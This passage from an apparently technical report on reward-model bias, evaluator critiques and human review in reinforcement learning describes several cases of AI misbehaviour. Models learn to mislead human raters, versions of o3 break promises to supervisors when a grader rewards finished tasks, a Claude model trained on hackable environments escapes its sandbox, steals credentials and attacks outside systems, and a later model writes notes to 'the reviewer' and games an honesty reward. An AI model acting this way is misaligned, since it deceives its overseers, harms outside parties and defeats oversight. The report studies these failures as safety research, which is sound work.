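$$\Delta(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid A(y)=1]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid A(y)=0]\,\Big]$$

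For each task $x$, we subtract the average reward of the answers without the feature from the average reward of those with it. We then average these differences over all tasks. The table shows an invented example with 16 answers to each of four tasks.

| Task | Average reward with a creature word | Average reward without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain black holes | 6.6 (4 answers) | 6.1 (12 answers) | +0.5 |
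| Fix a loop in a program | 8.3 (2 answers) | 8.0 (14 answers) | +0.3 |
| Suggest a dinner | 7.0 (2 answers) | 7.1 (14 answers) | −0.1 |
| Write a fantasy story | 4.4 (8 answers) | 4.0 (8 answers) | +0.4 |

The reward favors creature words in three of the four tasks, by about 0.28 points on average. The team must compare answers within each task to see this. If it pooled all 64 answers, those with creature words would average 5.8 and the others 6.6. The reward would then seem to penalize creatures, but only because creatures are common in fantasy stories, which get low rewards here.

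A gap of 0.28 is very hard to notice one answer at a time. If rewards for the same task have a standard deviation of about 1, an answer with a creature word would score higher than one without in only about 58% of pairs. The team would need roughly a hundred answers of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. But training can still exploit the gap. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for the trained policy, with optimization strength $\beta$ = 5, it multiplies the odds of a creature word by about four.

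OpenAI reported that the reward favored goblins in 76.2% of datasets, but not how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. A reward unaffected by mentions of goblins would favor them in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor, and chance alone would produce at least 16 about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI examined many reward signals, it was more likely to find one this lopsided by luck. But goblins were also concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which pointed to the same reward, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

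The comparison does not show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to encourage playfulness. The distinction makes little difference to what the policy learns, since it learns whatever accompanies high rewards, but it matters for the repair. If the reward favors whimsy in general, penalizing the word "goblin" may just lead the policy to mention other creatures, such as raccoons, more often. Scoring the same answer with and without its goblin, like the loan answers with and without a table, would help settle this.

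### Whether critiques would have caught the goblins

Critiques of individual answers would probably not have exposed this error. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so a critic would have seen a goblin metaphor as following instructions. A critic strict enough to object would also have objected to many other harmless metaphors, and reviewers would have rightly dismissed most of those complaints. A rationale might have been more useful, since an evaluator could have explicitly praised the goblin. But in any one case, a vivid metaphor is a sensible reason to reward a playful answer.

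OpenAI did not test this, but a controlled experiment supports it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on instruction-following tasks and health questions. An AI judge scored each answer, and the researchers added half a point whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In one of those six, where the bonus was for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 when trained without a bonus.

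The researchers then gave several AI detectors the training records, without revealing the planted bias. Two monitors that examined the outputs one step at a time missed three of the six cases, although one of them could also see the rewards. Agents that could compare early outputs with late ones found all six. The best agent's estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, in runs where it began between steps 68 and 478. Because the policy exploited a bias in all six runs, the comparison does not measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

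Comparison also helps with errors that are at least partly visible in a single attempt. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) asked models to find cheating in records of programming work. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when given one record at a time and 63% when given records in groups.

The policy also began exploiting some planted biases sooner than others. In the instruction-following runs, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the policy was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (0.53), and the policy began exploiting it around step 478. The other runs followed the same pattern, though six runs is a small sample. If the pattern holds more widely, policies will often first exploit biases involving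 features of good answers, which critics have the least reason to question.

### Finding biases nobody has named

Someone has to name a feature before a with-and-without comparison can test it. OpenAI had "goblin" on its list because one researcher happened to have seen a few. Developers still need to check for familiar biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. But they also found new biases, involving answer order and the styles of particular models, that a check limited to familiar biases would have missed.

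Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for biases in a reward model. They collected answers from several open models on 20 topics and scored them with Skywork-V2-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model then suggested features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. To test each feature, they had another model add it to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. The feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a second judge, usually preferred the answers without it. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and repeated the test, trying 320 candidates per topic.

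Seventeen candidates from seven topics remained after further checks, including a manual one that removed duplicates and features people wouldn't mind. The researchers confirmed 10 of them on new prompts. The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. A typo in one of the sampled answers led the search to test spelling mistakes and then repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. It then tested extra spacing, which raised the reward.

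The search describes each bias in words, so a person can read and question it. One candidate was a bias toward unsourced quotations attributed to officials in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they tested invented details in general. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the versions with them in only 16% of comparisons.

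This search might well have missed the goblins. In tests with planted biases, it rarely suggested the right feature when few of the sampled answers contained it, and goblins may be rare in answers sampled without the Nerdy prompt. The second judge is a bigger obstacle because it looks at only one pair of answers at a time. If it didn't mark an answer down for a single goblin, the search would discard the feature, however much the reward favored it. A team looking for habits should therefore also read the list of features that raise the reward a lot and that the second judge doesn't mark down.

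The opposite problem is a real bias that never affects training. For example, if a policy never writes three spaces between words, a reward for doing so does no harm. The researchers acknowledge this but think such biases are worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will exploit.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain a reward model's choices directly. It reads two answers and lists behaviors that might account for the difference in reward. They tested each behavior twice, by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and by removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. They then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests. Across three reward models, 38 to 48% of its explanations passed both, up from 25 to 40% before this training. More than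 half still failed at least one test, so a reviewer should treat each explanation as a guess until someone has tested it.

Biases can also come from the human choices that reward models learn from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyzed seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and took the difference. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recurring components, to reduce each difference to about four active features out of 32. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, and measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

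Two checks compared the feature descriptions with people's judgments. In one dataset, annotators had written reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices, and rated all 47 as understandable and 41 as helpful.

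In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and people had chosen the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no loss of overall performance. Having a description of the pattern let the researchers find all 1,000 pairs at once, though reviewers reading pairs one at a time could have corrected some of the same labels.

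Descriptions can also mislead. In another dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, though the figure alone could be mistaken for hostility to the subject. Reversing these labels would have been a mistake, but a reward model could still learn from them to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

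### Counting and grouping critiques

Individual critiques can supply the features for these audits. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a tool in which an AI judge writes a critique of every answer. A language model shortens the critiques, lists the recurring issues, and links each critique to the issues it mentions. The developer gets a count for each issue and can look up the answers whose critiques mention it. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a judge's explanations to look for biases in the judge itself. The judge explains verdicts it got wrong, a second model extracts possible biases from the explanations, and further tests check whether those biases are real.

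Counting mistakes by cause can show which problem to fix first. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorts the mistakes of three AI judges that compared long research reports. Well over half occurred because the judges paid too little attention to what mattered most under the grading criteria. In one case, all three preferred a report with recent citations and concrete test results, although it completely missed the question that carried the most weight. The judges made this mistake at about the same rate, so a panel of all three would not have solved the problem.

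Counting complaints would not be enough to find the goblins, though, because a critic looking for faults might never mention them. A team could instead have a model describe each answer, including features that seem harmless. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) did something similar at Anthropic with AI auditors, which are models trained to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. A small model summarized the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, and the researchers grouped the summaries into 14 types to compare what auditors learned from different rewards. Some early rewards had taught auditors to manufacture alarming findings.

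Groups can be too broad or too narrow. A group labeled "playful language" would have hidden the goblins among thousands of ordinary jokes. OpenAI began by counting the words "goblin" and "gremlin", which missed the raccoons and pigeons. A group labeled "creature metaphors" would have covered all of them, but a person would still have had to read some examples to learn that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

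Counting also misses any reason that an evaluator never gives. GPT-4o never mentioned the date labels that swayed its verdicts, so a team would have counted zero mentions however many rationales it collected. Reviewers may trust a neat list of issues as readily as a single critique. Before changing a reward, a team should therefore test each suspected feature by comparing scores with and without it. Then someone has to decide how often the feature should appear, because mentioning a goblin once a month may be fine even though mentioning one in every answer is not.

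## Does correcting an evaluator's reasons improve the trained model?

Finding and repairing a bad reward is worth the effort only if the policy improves, which supporters of critiques mostly assume it will. Better reasons can help the policy only by changing the scores it receives. The new scores must also be right for answers the policy writes later in training, which may differ a lot from the ones reviewers examined.

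### More accurate labels, worse rewards

The assumption fails if a critic replaces people's scattered mistakes with consistent ones, as McAleese and colleagues warned it might. In an invented example, reviewers compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong. In 150 of the pairs, the wrong answer contains a neat table. Working alone, reviewers choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, with or without a table. With a critic that finds every error in prose but never checks the numbers in a table, they choose the wrong answer in 100 of the 150 pairs with a table and make no mistakes on the other pairs.

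| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 80% | 90% |
| Correct labels, pairs with a table | 80% | 33% |

The critic-assisted labels are more accurate, but they produce a worse reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, in the pairs with a table, a reward model that learns the unaided labels scores the correct answer 1.4 points higher, while one that learns the critic-assisted labels scores the wrong answer 0.7 points higher. With optimization strength $\beta = 5$, training on the reward from the unaided labels would multiply the odds of the correct answer by about 1,000, and training on the reward from the critic-assisted labels would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 32.

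A team that measured only label accuracy would count this critic as a success. To find the problem, the team would have to train a policy on each set of rewards and compare the results, which takes far more resources than checking labels.

### Two evaluators with nearly equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On each of three benchmarks, their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But RRM-32B's rate of spurious correctness (correct preferences with rationales that miss the real reasons) was 17 to 26 points higher.

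The researchers used each evaluator to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. Another model wrote a reference answer to each prompt in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 if the evaluator preferred its answer to the reference, and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the reference also received −1. The reward did not depend on the evaluator's rationale.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The researchers also tested the policies at intervals on mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on these tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, which the reward alone would not have shown.

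This one counterexample shows that similar benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee similar policies, but it doesn't show that poor reasons caused the collapse. The two evaluators also differed in other ways that could have mattered. RRM-32B is larger than Qwen3-14B and was trained specifically as a reward model, while Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy.

Lai and colleagues therefore looked at more evaluators. On HelpSteer3, across seven evaluators, the average performance of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the evaluator was right for the right reason, but only 0.37 with its accuracy. Most of that gap comes from one evaluator, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the paper's published scores without it gives about 0.90 for right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy. The gap remains wider on the other two benchmarks (0.81 for right reasons against 0.66 for accuracy,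 and 0.92 against 0.65). Right reasons still look like the better predictor, but six evaluators are too few to settle the matter.

### Rewarding the evaluator for its reasons

A better test changes the reasons of one evaluator and leaves as much else as possible alone. The training method in *R-Align* comes close to this. It turns the test for spurious correctness into a reward. Gemini-3-Pro again writes the reference rationales, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is cheaper to run, checks the evaluator's rationales against them during training. The evaluator's reward is

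$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the preference is correct and the rationale matches}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example about the failed presentation, an evaluator that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points would earn 1 if only the preference counted, but here it earns 0 until it mentions empathy.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same pairs, rewarding only the correct preference. The table shows each evaluator's accuracy and spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, and the average scores of the policies trained with it. A program can check the answers to the four mathematics, science and code tests, while AI judges grade the three conversation tests.

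| Evaluator | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy: math, science, code | Policy: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | 64.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, labels only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
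| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 63.4 | 69.5 |

The two trained 8B evaluators provide the paper's best evidence. They started from the same model, learned from the same pairs and had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. The R-Align evaluator had less spurious correctness, and the policy trained with it did better on both groups of tests. That policy did worse on one further test, of unusual instructions (26.9 against 30.3), but was still ahead on average across all eight tests. The 14B results are similar, but the 14B R-Align evaluator was also more accurate, by almost four points on RewardBench 2, which may explain some of its policy's lead.

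The untrained and label-trained 14B evaluators fit the theory less well. Training on labels alone made the evaluator's reasons clearly worse, but the policy trained with that evaluator did about as well as the one trained with the untrained evaluator. A small gain in accuracy may have made up for the worse reasons, or reasons may matter less than the correlations suggest.

Every policy in the table also ended up slightly worse at mathematics, science and code than before training. The policies improved only on tests scored by AI judges, whose preferences may resemble the evaluators'. R-Align's lead over label-only training on the tests with checkable answers (3.0 points for the 8B evaluator and 1.5 for the 14B one) is therefore more persuasive than its lead on the conversation tests.

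It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from sound reasons or from a better teacher. Gemini-3-Pro is a much stronger model than either evaluator, and only the R-Align evaluators learned from its rationales. To test this, researchers could train another evaluator on references in which Gemini-3-Pro defends the correct preference with irrelevant reasons. If policies trained with that evaluator improved just as much, sound reasons would not explain the benefit.

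### Learning from critiques that people wrote

Two other methods use reasons that people wrote, so they are more relevant to a team whose reviewers record what is wrong with an answer. Both use the human reviews in HelpSteer3, but they compare an evaluator's rationale with them differently.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the RM-NLHF method compares the main arguments in the evaluator's critique with those in a human's. GPT-5-mini extracts these arguments, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates an F1 score for their overlap. The evaluator gets a reward of 1 for a correct preference, plus a fixed bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. If the preference is wrong, it gets no bonus, even if its arguments are good.

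Suppose the human critique makes two core arguments. An evaluator that makes four, including those two, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it makes seven, including the same two, its F1 score falls to 0.44 and it gets no bonus.

The researchers added this penalty for extra arguments because they had first rewarded recall alone, and the evaluator learned to list as many criticisms as possible. Its training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse, which shows that an evaluator can hack a reward for good reasons just as a policy can hack its reward. The F1 score stopped the evaluator from listing so many criticisms, but after long training it began repeating the same one, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

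GPT-5-mini judges rationales much more reliably when it can compare them with a human critique. On 49 rationales that the researchers labeled by hand, it was right 49% of the time when they only asked whether a rationale was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the rationale's core arguments with the human critique.

Few datasets include such critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for rationales on the rest of the data. They kept updating this model as the evaluator changed, because a fixed version became steadily less accurate. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed was simpler, but it worked worse than giving no bonus.

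RM-NLHF made evaluators somewhat more accurate. Averaging the paper's seven benchmark scores gives 63.4% for the 7B evaluator, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, which doesn't match its seven scores.) Each evaluator was then used to train a policy. Four AI judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and those of the other policy 39%, with the rest ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the preference.

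In a separate experiment, each evaluator chose the best of several programs written by one model. The table gives the percentage of chosen programs that passed the tests in the HumanEval+ benchmark, which don't use an AI judge.

| Programs to choose from | Evaluator trained on labels only | Evaluator trained with RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
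| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

The label-trained evaluator chose programs slightly worse than chance, and giving it more to choose from never helped. This resembles training, where stronger optimization exposes more of an evaluator's mistakes. The RM-NLHF evaluator improved when it had more programs to choose from. The gap between the two evaluators was much smaller on mathematics problems, at 67.6% against 66.0% with eight answers.

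Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that turning a human critique into a single number wastes most of its content. They train one model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, using lists derived from the human critiques. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the evaluator's rationale. With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the score is

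$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose the loan example has three key points: the table applies the annual rate every month, its total is therefore too high, and the plain answer is correct. A rationale that covers two of these and leaves out the total scores 0.8. If it instead says the total is too low, it scores 0.67, because a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The evaluator earns a bonus proportional to this score, but only if its preference is correct.

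EnGRICH also uses the labels when all of the evaluator's attempts at a pair reach the wrong preference. These attempts all earn zero, so the evaluator has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then takes one failed attempt, shows the evaluator which points it missed or got wrong, and prompts it to try again without revealing the correct preference. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the old one in training.

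Li and colleagues trained evaluators on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. Across seven benchmarks, an evaluator based on Gemma3-12B averaged 70.3% accuracy when trained with EnGRICH and 67.4% when trained on labels alone. With their own version of RM-NLHF, it averaged 67.2%, so RM-NLHF had no advantage over label-only training. With a smaller evaluator, RM-NLHF's advantage was only 0.4 points (66.3% against 65.9%). As a competing team, Li and colleagues may not have tuned RM-NLHF as well as its inventors did, but their results make the original gain look fragile.

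In both papers, critiques on a minority of the data were not enough by themselves. When Li and colleagues used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, accuracy was 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. Accuracy improved only when the model that writes key points also supplied them for the other 48,000 pairs. If a team collects critiques from its reviewers, much of the training signal would therefore come from a model's extrapolation from those critiques, which may contain errors of its own.

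EnGRICH also produced better policies. The researchers used the Gemma3-12B evaluators to train a small Qwen3 policy for 100 steps.

| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Labels only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

AI judges grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but programs grade IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows instructions about things like length and format. The EnGRICH policy was the only one in the table whose IFEval score improved. It beat the label-only policy by about 18 of the benchmark's 541 prompts, which is a modest but real gain if it holds up in further runs.

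### Reasons that only sound human

These methods could also teach an evaluator to give the reasons people give without changing how it decides. All three rewards depend only on the preference and the text of the rationale. An evaluator that favors tables without disclosing it would receive the full reward whenever the answer with the table was better and its rationale gave the reasons a person would give.

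The usual measures of success can't rule this out, because they measure what the evaluator was trained to do. Li and colleagues report that the reward for key points cut the share of correct preferences with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. They count a critique as unreliable when its core arguments don't agree well with the human critique. After RM-NLHF training, an evaluator used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 after label-only training. It wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. One would expect these changes whether the evaluator had learned to look for serious flaws or had only learned the vocabulary of people who do.

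Some evidence suggests that correcting an evaluator's reasons improves the content of its critiques, not only their style. In the RM-NLHF study, an editing model rewrote answers using only the evaluator's critiques, and 87.2% of the rewritten programs worked, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the label-trained evaluator. Li and colleagues also found that their critiques led to better revisions. A change of style alone would not fix programs, so the critiques must have contained more correct information about the answers.

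Rewarding the reasons also improved the evaluator's preferences. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for key points but kept the rest of EnGRICH, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%. This doesn't show that the evaluator decides for the reasons people give. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, improved the accuracy of reward models by 3.7% to 7.3% with critiques that a model wrote itself, so practice at writing critiques may help even if no person supplies the reasons. But EnGRICH's results improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same preference labels, which suggests that the human text contributed something.

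Training an evaluator on human reasons could even make a bias harder for a reviewer to diagnose, because the evaluator would stop praising bullet points in its critiques, for example, even if it still preferred them.

A team could check by scoring the loan answers with and without a table, before and after training. If the table's 1.2-point effect shrinks, the evaluator has improved. If the effect stays the same but the rationales stop mentioning tables, the evaluator has become harder to debug.

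### Policies that learn to persuade

While developers improve the evaluator, the policy keeps learning whatever earns a high score, which can include persuading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training policies on question answering and programming made people approve of their answers more often, but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. The table shows how often people misjudged whether an answer was right.

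| Task and reward model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People did worse than chance with the reward model built for the questions. They accepted many more wrong answers, often with complete confidence. The policies were from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so they could give fewer wrong answers, but those wrong answers could also be more convincing.

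The study supports the idea that better rewards produce better policies. When the researchers trained policies on a reward based on actual correctness, the wrong answers that remained misled people far less often. The policies trained on the flawed reward had apparently learned to persuade because it gave persuasive answers higher scores.

But it is a problem for a team that plans to correct rewards late in training. By then the policy may have learned to produce errors that reviewers don't notice and so can't correct. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors in early outputs, before the policy has had much training on the evaluator's rewards.

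### Policies that reason about the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its evaluator rewards. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as capabilities training continued. Such reasoning doesn't prove that a model acts on it, so Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to find out whether models do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader (the evaluator, in this report's terms) rewards.

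Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model might reward hack without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model might also behave perfectly because it expects the grader to reward that. In an example from a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

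Prompts like this are a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers instead changed what the model believed. They trained two copies on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a behavior $f$ and a developer that wants the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

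$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader wants it}-\text{rate of } f \text{ if the developer wants it}$$

A model that follows its developer has a negative gap, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap also tended to grow during training on harmless questions of programming style, such as which kind of loop to use.

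To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose behavior they already knew. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits its developers' view that it had not learned to hack as thoroughly.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

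Where reward-seeking does occur, it limits what a corrected reward can achieve. Suppose reviewers fix an evaluator that rewards broken promises, and the policy starts keeping its promises. The fix appears to have worked, but the policy may have learned only that this evaluator now rewards honesty. The late version of o3 behaved much like this. It broke its promises at close to the higher rate before reading any of the documents, but kept most of them after learning that the grader valued them.

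Critiques can't distinguish an honest policy from a reward-seeking one during training if the evaluator is accurate. Both policies give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the rewards contain no error to find. Repairs are still useful, because a wrong reward would push both policies toward worse behavior. But the team also needs to know how the policy behaves when it doesn't expect the repaired evaluator to score it.

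Telling the policy that a different grader is in charge may not reveal this. When the researchers put a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict with the user as a test and sided with the user. Training copies of the policy on invented documents makes the test harder for it to detect, but this takes two extra training runs for each belief, so a team would probably do it only for a few important versions of the policy.

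## Can human review keep pace with training?

Correcting a reward helps most before the policy has learned much from the error. But training produces rewards far faster than people can read critiques of them. A critic narrows the reading to the rewards it flags, and reviewers then have to check which flags are correct.

### A review that makes the rewards worse

In an invented example, a team has 100,000 rewards, of which 2% are wrong. Its critic objects to 80% of the wrong rewards and 10% of the right ones. Reviewers accept 90% of the valid objections and 20% of the invalid ones, and change a reward whenever they accept an objection to it.

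| | Wrong rewards | Right rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Critic objects | 1,600 | 9,800 |
| Reviewers change the reward | 1,440 | 1,960 |

The critic raises 11,400 objections, and only 14% of them are valid. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 1,140 hours, or almost three weeks for ten people working full time. The reviewers fix 1,440 wrong rewards but make 1,960 correct ones wrong, so the number of errors rises from 2,000 to 2,520.

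To break even, the reviewers would have to spoil no more than 1,440 of the 9,800 right rewards that the critic objects to. They must therefore accept fewer than about 14.7% of the invalid objections. The earlier formula for the net number of corrected rewards gives the general limit. In the same notation (here $b$ is 2%, $R$ 80%, $F$ 10%, $a_1$ 90% and $a_0$ 20%), review reduces errors only if

$$a_0 < \frac{bR}{(1-b)F}\,a_1$$

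The share of invalid objections that these reviewers could accept and still do some good depends heavily on how common errors are. If 10% of the rewards were wrong, they could accept almost 80%. If only 0.5% were wrong, the limit would be 3.6%. A team that cleans up its rewards therefore needs a more precise critic or more careful reviewers for the next round.

A second reviewer can help a great deal. Suppose another person checks the 3,400 objections the first reviewers accepted, with the same acceptance rates, and the team changes a reward only if both agree. The review then fixes 1,296 rewards and makes 392 correct ones wrong, leaving 1,096 errors. The second check takes an extra 340 hours. But this estimate assumes the two people make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same persuasive critique.

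### Anthropic's review of training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes in detail how human review of training environments has fallen behind. A fault in an environment's tests or grader can produce wrong rewards each time the policy attempts the task, so one reviewer's decision can affect thousands of rewards.

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and it has since been building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. The tools grew from a few classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to an automated review of every environment before and during training. When the review flagged an environment, a person had to decide whether the flag was right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and reward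 hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

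A freeze clears a backlog but doesn't by itself stop a new one from forming. If 30 flawed environments arrive each week and staff can repair 20, the backlog reaches 100 in ten weeks. A five-week freeze would clear the backlog, but it would start growing again the next week. Anthropic therefore also changed its process. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and the company asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it during the freeze. Every repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before it could be used in another training run.

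Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It doesn't report how often this happened or what share of all flags were false. False alarms were probably common enough to make some dismissals seem reasonable, since Anthropic plans to make its monitors more precise as well as tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

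Tighter criteria make more sense for environments than they would for single labels. Wrongly changing a label is about as bad as wrongly leaving it alone. But wrongly removing an environment costs some staff time and a little training data, while leaving a broken one in place lets the policy practice the wrong behavior over and over. If a reviewer thinks a flag has probability $p$ of being right, removing the environment is the better choice when

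$$p > \frac{C_{\text{removal}}}{C_{\text{removal}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{removal}}$ is the cost of removing a sound environment and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of keeping a broken one. If a miss is ten times as costly, the reviewer should remove the environment even when the flag has only a 9% chance of being right.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested how much harm missed reward errors could cause. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched unauthorized attacks. The trained model still appeared aligned in tests without a clear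 grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving, so ordinary alignment tests could easily have missed the problem.

This experiment is close to a worst case because the researchers chose environments with known flaws. It doesn't show how many flawed environments a normal training run can tolerate. Anthropic suspects that flaws it missed contributed to real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems during security tests, but its later investigation found no single root cause in training.

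### Returning to an earlier version of the policy

Even a correct decision may come after the policy has learned the bad behavior. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of partners in April. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had also started doing this on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

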